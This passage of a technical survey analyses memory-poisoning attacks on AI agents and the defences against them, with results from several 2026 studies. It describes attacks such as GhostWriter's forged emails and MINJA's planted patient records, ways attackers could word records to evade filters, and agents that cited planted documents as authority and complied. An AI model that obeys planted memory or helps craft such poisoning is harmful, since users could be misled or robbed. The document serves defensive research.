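False alarms, noted earlier for word statistics, affect any filter and get worse as planted records become rarer. Suppose a filter detects 95% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 items. The first row uses the share of spam in the web sample by Ntoulas and colleagues, and the other two use assumed shares.

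| Share of bad items | Bad items flagged | Honest items flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% | 1,311 | 86 | 94% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the filter flags about 105 honest records for each planted record it catches. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or fewer than one honest record in 10,000.

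A second filter could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, raising an alarm only when both filters flag a record would make about 47% of alarms correct and still catch 90% of planted records. In practice, two filters that check the same text tend to make some of the same mistakes. A filter that checks the sender and one that checks the text should have fewer mistakes in common.

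The operator can also apply the filter only where attacks are more likely or more harmful. If one in 100 records about payments from unknown senders were planted, about half the alarms would be correct, as in the second row.

Human review looks easier for one user than for a large service. A store of 2,000 records would produce about 20 false alarms, which the user could read in a few minutes. But only one in five such stores would contain a planted record, so most users would see only false alarms and might start approving everything. A provider with a million such stores would have about 20 million false alarms, far too many for its staff to check.

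### One agent or a million users

A large provider can make up for some of this by looking for the same attack in many memory stores, as a search engine looks for the same text on many domains. Suppose an attacker sends the same message to 100 users, and a filter has a 5% chance of recognising it each time. The operator of a single self-hosted agent will probably miss it. A provider that serves all 100 users has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one copy, if the chances are independent, and can then search for the others. Microsoft found the "Summarize with AI" links this way, by examining a large volume of email traffic.

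The provider can also keep its filter on its own servers, improve it for every user at once, and block a sender or website everywhere. The attacker loses far more when a block applies to a million users. A self-hosted agent gets a better filter only when its owner installs an update, and the attacker can study that update too.

These advantages have limits. To compare stores, a provider must examine private data, which users may not want and the provider may have promised not to do. It could compare short codes computed from each text instead of the text itself, but an attacker can use a language model to reword the message for every target, so the codes may not match. A provider that counts only copies may also mistake an honest mass message, such as an airline's notice about a cancelled flight, for a campaign. And an attacker who targets one person's bank account leaves just one copy to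 find, even at the largest provider.

### Undoing what an agent stored

Unlike a search company, which can remove a page from its index but not from the web, a memory operator controls the whole store and can log every write. This makes possible the repairs described in the sections on freshness and trust.

The same control makes false alarms less harmful, because the software can hide a suspicious record instead of deleting it and restore it if the user objects. Hiding 1% of legitimate records still does harm if one of them lists an allergy, so the software would need to tell the user when a hidden record matches a request.

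Removing a false record from memory doesn't reverse what the agent has already done because of it. The operator can restore the landlord's old bank account number, but the agent may have already sent the rent to the wrong account. The operator also has to know that a record is false before correcting it. If moderators delete a planted comment from Reddit, a search engine should detect the change when it next crawls the page, but an agent that has already stored the claim will keep it. Memory software could likewise revisit the web pages behind its records and flag any claim that has disappeared. However, pages also change for innocent reasons, and rechecking a forged email wouldn't expose it because its text stays the same.

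## Whether to defend at writing, retrieval or action

An operator can refuse to store a planted record, keep it out of search results, or block the action it leads to. The search defences described so far mostly work on ranking, and a short argument suggests that agent memory should rely on ranking too:

1. A planted record does harm only if the system retrieves it.
2. Whether the system retrieves it depends on its score.
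3. An operator can make a high score costly to fake.
4. Securing the scores therefore contains the harm.

### The argument for better ranking

A planted record can do harm even if no search ever returns it. In Zep, for example, a forged email can cause the landlord's true account to be marked as outdated, even if the email ranks badly in searches. If new claims must be confirmed before they replace old facts, a planted record nearly always has to be retrieved to do harm.

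Scores also don't control text that reaches the model without a search, such as Letta's core memory or the whole memory of HERMES, one of the agents that Dash and colleagues studied. In the mixed-domain tests by Yang and colleagues, Letta still supplied planted text in over half of the tasks set more than 30 sessions after the attack, while most other systems retrieved it less often over time. Better ranking can't fix this, but core memory is small, so an operator can reserve it for statements the user has confirmed and leave everything else to be ranked in searches.

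The third premise looks doubtful because a fluent sentence on the right subject is easy to write. But some signals are outside the attacker's control, such as the authenticated sender and the time of arrival, and an attacker may also have to give up influence to avoid detection. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that prepare company reports from a shared memory. The attacker uploads one document, worded as company policy, that leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in the reports. To affect all three agents, the document must match three different kinds of query, whereas no legitimate document in the test matched more than one.

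That difference makes the planted document easy to spot. Ahad and colleagues tried 25 rewrites meant to hide it by narrowing the queries it matched. Eleven got below the detection threshold, but none of those still worked as an attack. An attacker could still upload several narrow documents, one for each agent. The test would also work less well for a personal memory, where a legitimate record about an allergy should match requests about restaurants, flights and medicines.

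Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because securing the scores only makes retrieval of a planted record less likely. Someone using a search engine can read a bad result and ignore it, but an agent may obey it. In 59 of the 65 valid cases that Ahad and colleagues tested, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning and then complied. Agents often ignore planted text, as the MemoryDojo results showed, but this only lowers the risk per task and doesn't remove it.

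Suppose better ranking cuts the chance of harm to 1% per task. Over 200 tasks, the agent would cause two harmful results on average, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the tasks are independent. Two biased hotel recommendations in 200 may be tolerable, but one rent payment to a thief isn't. Ranking is therefore a good defense against small harms that add up, but a poor one when a single failure would do serious damage.

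### Control at writing: AM-Sentry against GhostWriter

If a defense stops a record from being stored, its later rank doesn't matter. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this approach against their own attack, GhostWriter. The attacker can reach the agent, an office assistant, only by sending it an email or a calendar invitation. The message might say that a colleague has a new email address, so that the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

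The attacker rewords the message to bring it closer to likely requests, so that the agent is more likely to retrieve it. The attack by Pulipaka and colleagues does much the same with a list of expected questions, but this one uses public emails on the same topic. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the agent uses.

Torres and colleagues ran 16 attack scenarios, five times each, on five memory designs and four language models. Each agent's memory already held records from a simulated working week. Without a defence, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL, which stores past action plans as examples, was the least affected, at 28–63% depending on the model.

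When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85% of the attack messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

The proposed defence, AM-Sentry, has a saving policy with three levels of strictness. The loosest level asks a language model only whether a record seems useful. It let through nearly all planted records with two of the models and about 80% with a third. The middle level has the model give four scores between 0 and 1: *o* for how identifiable the origin is, *r* for how reliable the information is, *t* for how much the record resembles an instruction, and *u* for usefulness. The software then calculates

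$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

and stores the record only if *U* is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score *V* is below 0.6. The table shows *V* for the values that Torres and colleagues suggest.

| Type of record (*t*) | Client (*o* = 0.5) | Untrusted sender (*o* = 0.2) | Unknown origin (*o* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Workflow (0.7) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
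| Preference (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact information (0.1) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of these combinations reach 0.6. The vulnerability score therefore never blocks a false email address, whoever sends it, although that is one of GhostWriter's examples. The usefulness score may not block it either, because an essential record with no reliability still gets *U* = 0.6. This helps explain why the middle level let through 70–84% of planted records with Gemini-2.5-Flash and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

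The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any record that the model flags as a potential harmful influence on the agent's behaviour. If a record passes, the software combines the other six scores, and a second model checks whether the text has manipulated the first. Even a message from an untrusted outsider can pass if it involves no sensitive data and scores well on only one of the four less important items, so most of the protection comes from the model's assessment of harm.

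That judgment was good in three of the four models, which stored an average of 15% of planted records at the strictest level. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, stored 77% at that level. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could tune an attack against the checklist, as MemoryDojo's optimiser did against each memory system.

### Records that are harmless until combined

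A check at writing usually sees one record at a time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, also called *MemPoison* but unrelated to the attack of that name described earlier, to test what such checks miss. It has 1,227 cases at three levels:

- A single record is harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's software service.
- Several records look harmless separately. One says that there are two deployment environments, another says that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker.
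- A record has no effect until an ordinary situation activates it, such as a request for the month-end report.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks the agents got right and the percentage of attacks that produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks right | Single record | Several records | Activated later |
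|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check at writing | 93.7 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language-model judge at writing | 93.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Weighting by source reliability at retrieval | 94.0 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Combination of methods | 93.8 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check stopped about 90% of the attacks that used a single record, but only slightly more than half of those that used several. Weighting sources at retrieval helped mainly against attacks that used several records. Combining a check at writing, source weighting at retrieval and a filter for unusual records worked best.

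Gao and colleagues also measured how records depend on one another. They removed records from the search results and compared the new answers with the original one. If Δ*ᵢ* is the change after removing record *i*, and Δ*ᵢⱼ* is the change after removing both *i* and *j*, the interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

If an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so all three changes equal 1 and Ω is also 1. If each record contributes separately, Ω is zero. Ω averaged 0.18 for attacks with several records, so the records depended on each other somewhat, but much less than when an attack needs both.

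When an attack depends on several records, the defender has an advantage at retrieval because one search must return them all. If an attack needs three records and a search returns each independently with 80% probability, it returns all three only 51% of the time. In 39% of such attacks, the planted records got past the checks at writing but no search returned the full set. When a search did, the attack usually worked.

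The benchmark is good evidence against relying only on checks at writing, but it doesn't show that these checks are weak. Across all attacks, the consistency check at writing cut the success rate from 63% to 20%, while weighting at retrieval cut it only to 52%.

### Control at retrieval: screens, honest records and trust scores

AM-Sentry also screens each retrieved record before the agent reads it. A language model drops records that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

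Fewer than 12% of GhostWriter attacks succeeded on average when the strictest saving policy and the screen were used together, except with Llama, where 20% did. The screen probably added little to the strictest policy on the three stronger models. If the agents stored 15% of planted records and acted on them 60% of the time, about 9% of attacks would succeed even without a screen. The screen helped far more with the looser policies, and with Llama it caught many of the records that the saving policy let through.

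Honest records can also protect an agent's memory. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker uses ordinary queries to plant the claim that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent then gives a doctor the wrong patient's records.

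When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient, cut these rates to 7% and 0%. The honest records competed for places in the results and also gave the model correct examples to copy.

Retrieving more records weakened this protection:

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
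|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

In the test with ten records, the memory started with six honest records and the attacker planted four. A search returned practically all of them, so ranking no longer mattered. The attack still succeeded less often than with an empty memory, which suggests that honest records help even after a planted record has reached the model. This evidence is narrow because the test used one pair of patients and the system ranked records by the number of characters that differ between two texts, not by embeddings.

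Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tried giving every record a trust score from 0 to 1. The score depends on a model's judgment of the record, whether the answer matches known data, and whether the text contains suspicious patterns. It falls as the record ages. The system stores only records with high scores and filters them by score again at retrieval.

The scores failed in opposite ways with different models. GPT-4o-mini gave all 23 candidate records scores of 0.4 or less, so the system rejected every one, including the honest ones, and the memory stayed empty. Gemini-2.0-Flash gave 82 of 151 candidates a perfect 1.0 and scored the other 69 at 0.4 or less. Of the 82, 54 were planted, and no threshold could have separated them from the honest ones because they all had the same score.

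The age penalty could worsen the problem by favouring newly planted records, as recency scores do. A trust level based on provenance would avoid relying on a model to judge how convincing a text is, a quality that an attacker can improve.

### Control at action

Zep recommends that, at the action stage, a value from memory never authorise an action. If memory contains a new bank account for a supplier, the payment software ignores that number and looks up the approved account in the company's supplier database. Memory also can't grant permissions or remove a confirmation requirement. Ordinary program code enforces the rule, so persuasive text can't override it.

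*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives an example where this would help. A help-desk agent investigating a login problem for a user named Bob reads a log entry in which someone using a fake support address claims that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent plans to give Bob administrator access and records in memory that he has it. Because of that record, the agent trusts his requests in a later session. Software that checked the company's list of permissions before each action would refuse both the original change and the later requests.

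The operator can also watch for suspicious sequences of actions. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that look up email addresses through a visible memory tool. An attack on such an agent succeeds only if the agent calls that tool before sending the email. An uncompromised agent may do the same to look up a colleague's address, so an alarm should probably also require that the address is new or comes from an unverified source. This sequence doesn't appear if the software adds memory to the model's input automatically.

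Action checks have two main gaps. They can't catch harms that involve no checkable action, such as a wrong answer or a biased recommendation. Also, a private person often has no supplier database to check payment details against. A tenant's agent may have the landlord's account details only from an email. The best available check is then to ask the user, who can phone the landlord. The software can limit interruptions by asking only when a payment detail is new or supported only by unverified memory.

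### Labels that last between sessions

Information-flow control extends this kind of check to data as it moves through a system. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "external", and code checks the label before allowing certain uses. One such system, FIDES, works well within a session but loses its labels when the session ends. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, FIDES lost the planted document's label in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

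Their own version saves the label with the document in the memory store. When a later search returns an external document, the software removes any directives about which data fields to include, then passes the document to the agents. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks (97.3%). The defense works at writing and retrieval rather than at action, but it follows the same principle as Zep's rule, that the agent may treat outside text as information but not as instructions.

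The method finds directives by pattern matching, so an attacker can evade it by rewording them. It also fails to recognise external content once an agent has summarised it, because the summary gets an internal label. In the medical tests, two of the models kept including patient identifiers even after the software had removed the directive, because they had copied the practice from earlier reports in the memory.

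### What each control costs

Separate experiments tested these defences with different attacks and models, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The table shows the kinds of usefulness an operator gives up by using the defences.

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Cost to honest use |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Sentry's strictest saving policy | Planted records stored: 98% → 15% on three models | Answer score in A-MEM lower by up to 0.04 |
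| Combined defences tested by Gao and colleagues | Success: 63% → 11% | Ordinary tasks right: 94.4% → 93.8% |
| Trust scores with GPT-4o-mini | No planted record stored | No honest record stored |
| A-MemGuard, as tested by Ahad and colleagues | Missed half of the planted documents | Blocked 8 of 10 legitimate documents |
| Lasting labels | Blocked 97% | Genuine outside policies lose directives too |
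| Zep's rule for actions | Memory can't choose who gets paid | Needs a reliable record elsewhere, or the user's time |

The small average losses in the first two rows don't show which messages are affected. A real supplier's message about a new bank account looks much like GhostWriter's false one, so a filter strict enough to stop the attack will sometimes block the genuine update too. The agent will then keep using the old account, perhaps without anyone noticing why.

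A check at action avoids this choice, because the agent can store the supplier's message, mention it to the user and still pay only the approved account. This is the best reason to put the strictest control there for payments, permissions and messages to unfamiliar addresses, where one mistake can do serious harm. Checking every recommendation and everyday answer would take away most of the benefit of having an assistant. Filters at writing and better ranking at retrieval suit these better, since the operator can accept some errors in return for a more useful memory.

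### Finding the record that caused the harm

An operator may misdiagnose a failure caused by poisoned memory. Ahad and colleagues tested three existing methods for diagnosing agent errors on records of 64 such failures, and one method attributed all of them to the model. An operator who accepted this diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the planted document in memory, where it would cause the same failure again.

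An experimental test gave better results. It removes one document at a time, starting with those that searches return most often, and reruns the task until the harm disappears. The test found the responsible document in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones.

The test suits attacks that depend on a single record. If an attack needs three records, removing any one of them stops the harm, so the test finds one and leaves the other two. If the agent has made copies of a planted instruction, removing one copy may change nothing, and the test may find no cause. The operator would then have to remove groups of records, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

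### Removing the harm without losing the memory

Deleting everything would remove any planted record, so a fair test of repair must also count what survives. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for memory operations, uses a benchmark named PurgeBench with the score

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

*ER* is the share of planted material removed, *UR* is the share of useful memory kept, and *RR* is the resistance to the planted material coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because *ER* is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because *UR* is zero. A repair that removes 90% of the planted material, keeps 90% of the useful memory and has an *RR* of 0.8 scores 0.72.

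On a store with 30 planted entries, a set of detectors that look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets scored only 0.036, since a plausible false fact has neither. Tracing records by provenance and rolling the store back worked best. Memorywire and the benchmark come from the same developers, so an independent test would be useful.

Agents are less reliable when they do the repair themselves. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In one example, a document gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June, but the stored memory omits the date, so they become a permanent rule. Across all cases, the harmful content stayed in memory 84% of the time and led to the harmful result 50% of the time. When asked to clean up a poisoned memory, the agents removed the harmful content and kept every required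 honest memory in 56% of cases. Switching from an agent's built-in memory to another memory system changed this rate by as much as 41 percentage points.

Deletion can also leave the agent without the fact it needs. In a case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent stored the wrong name for a button on a web page, then a factual statement based on that name, and then a short answer based on the statement. Methods that only deleted memories removed the wrong answer, but the agent then gave other wrong answers. The successful repair deleted all three records, replayed the steps that had used them, and wrote corrected replacements. Such a repair requires a log of the agent's work and a reliable source for the correct value.

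### Lowering a record's weight instead of deleting it

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a method that works without first identifying the planted record. It multiplies each record's cosine similarity by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. A suspicious record's weight falls gradually until the record stops appearing in searches. The record stays in the store, so the operator can restore it after a mistake.

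To find suspicious records, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding and measures three things: how similar the noisy version is to the original, how much closer it is to the original than to the average of the whole store, and how "coherent" it remains. The formula for coherence is

$$E_{\text{coh}} = e^{2(s-1)}$$

where *s* is the similarity between the noisy version and the original. Coherence therefore contains no information that *s* doesn't already contain. If all embeddings have the same length, *s* also has the same distribution for every record, because the noise is equal in all directions. Only the comparison with the store's average then says anything about a record's position. Some embedding models do produce vectors of different lengths, so the method may work better with those.

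DREAM nevertheless cut AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2% and MINJA's from 91% to 2% on a hospital-records agent that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions rose from about 70% to 85% in the AgentPoison test and 77% in the MINJA test. DREAM also used 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard. On general-knowledge questions, however, MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time against DREAM, while a language-model auditor stopped it completely.

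DREAM may also forget useful records that the agent rarely needs. A record regains weight only if it looks stable and has proved useful often enough in past tasks. Otherwise, each round of repair multiplies its weight by

$$e^{-\lambda_0 (1 + k s_i)(1 - c_i)}$$

where *sᵢ* is how suspicious the record looks and *cᵢ* is its past usefulness. With the settings that gave the best accuracy on hospital records, λ₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 10, a fully suspicious record with no past usefulness keeps about 1% of its weight after one round. An entirely unsuspicious record that no task has used yet keeps 67%, and after five rounds only 14%. An allergy that the user mentioned once could fade this way, so the operator would need to exempt such records from decay.
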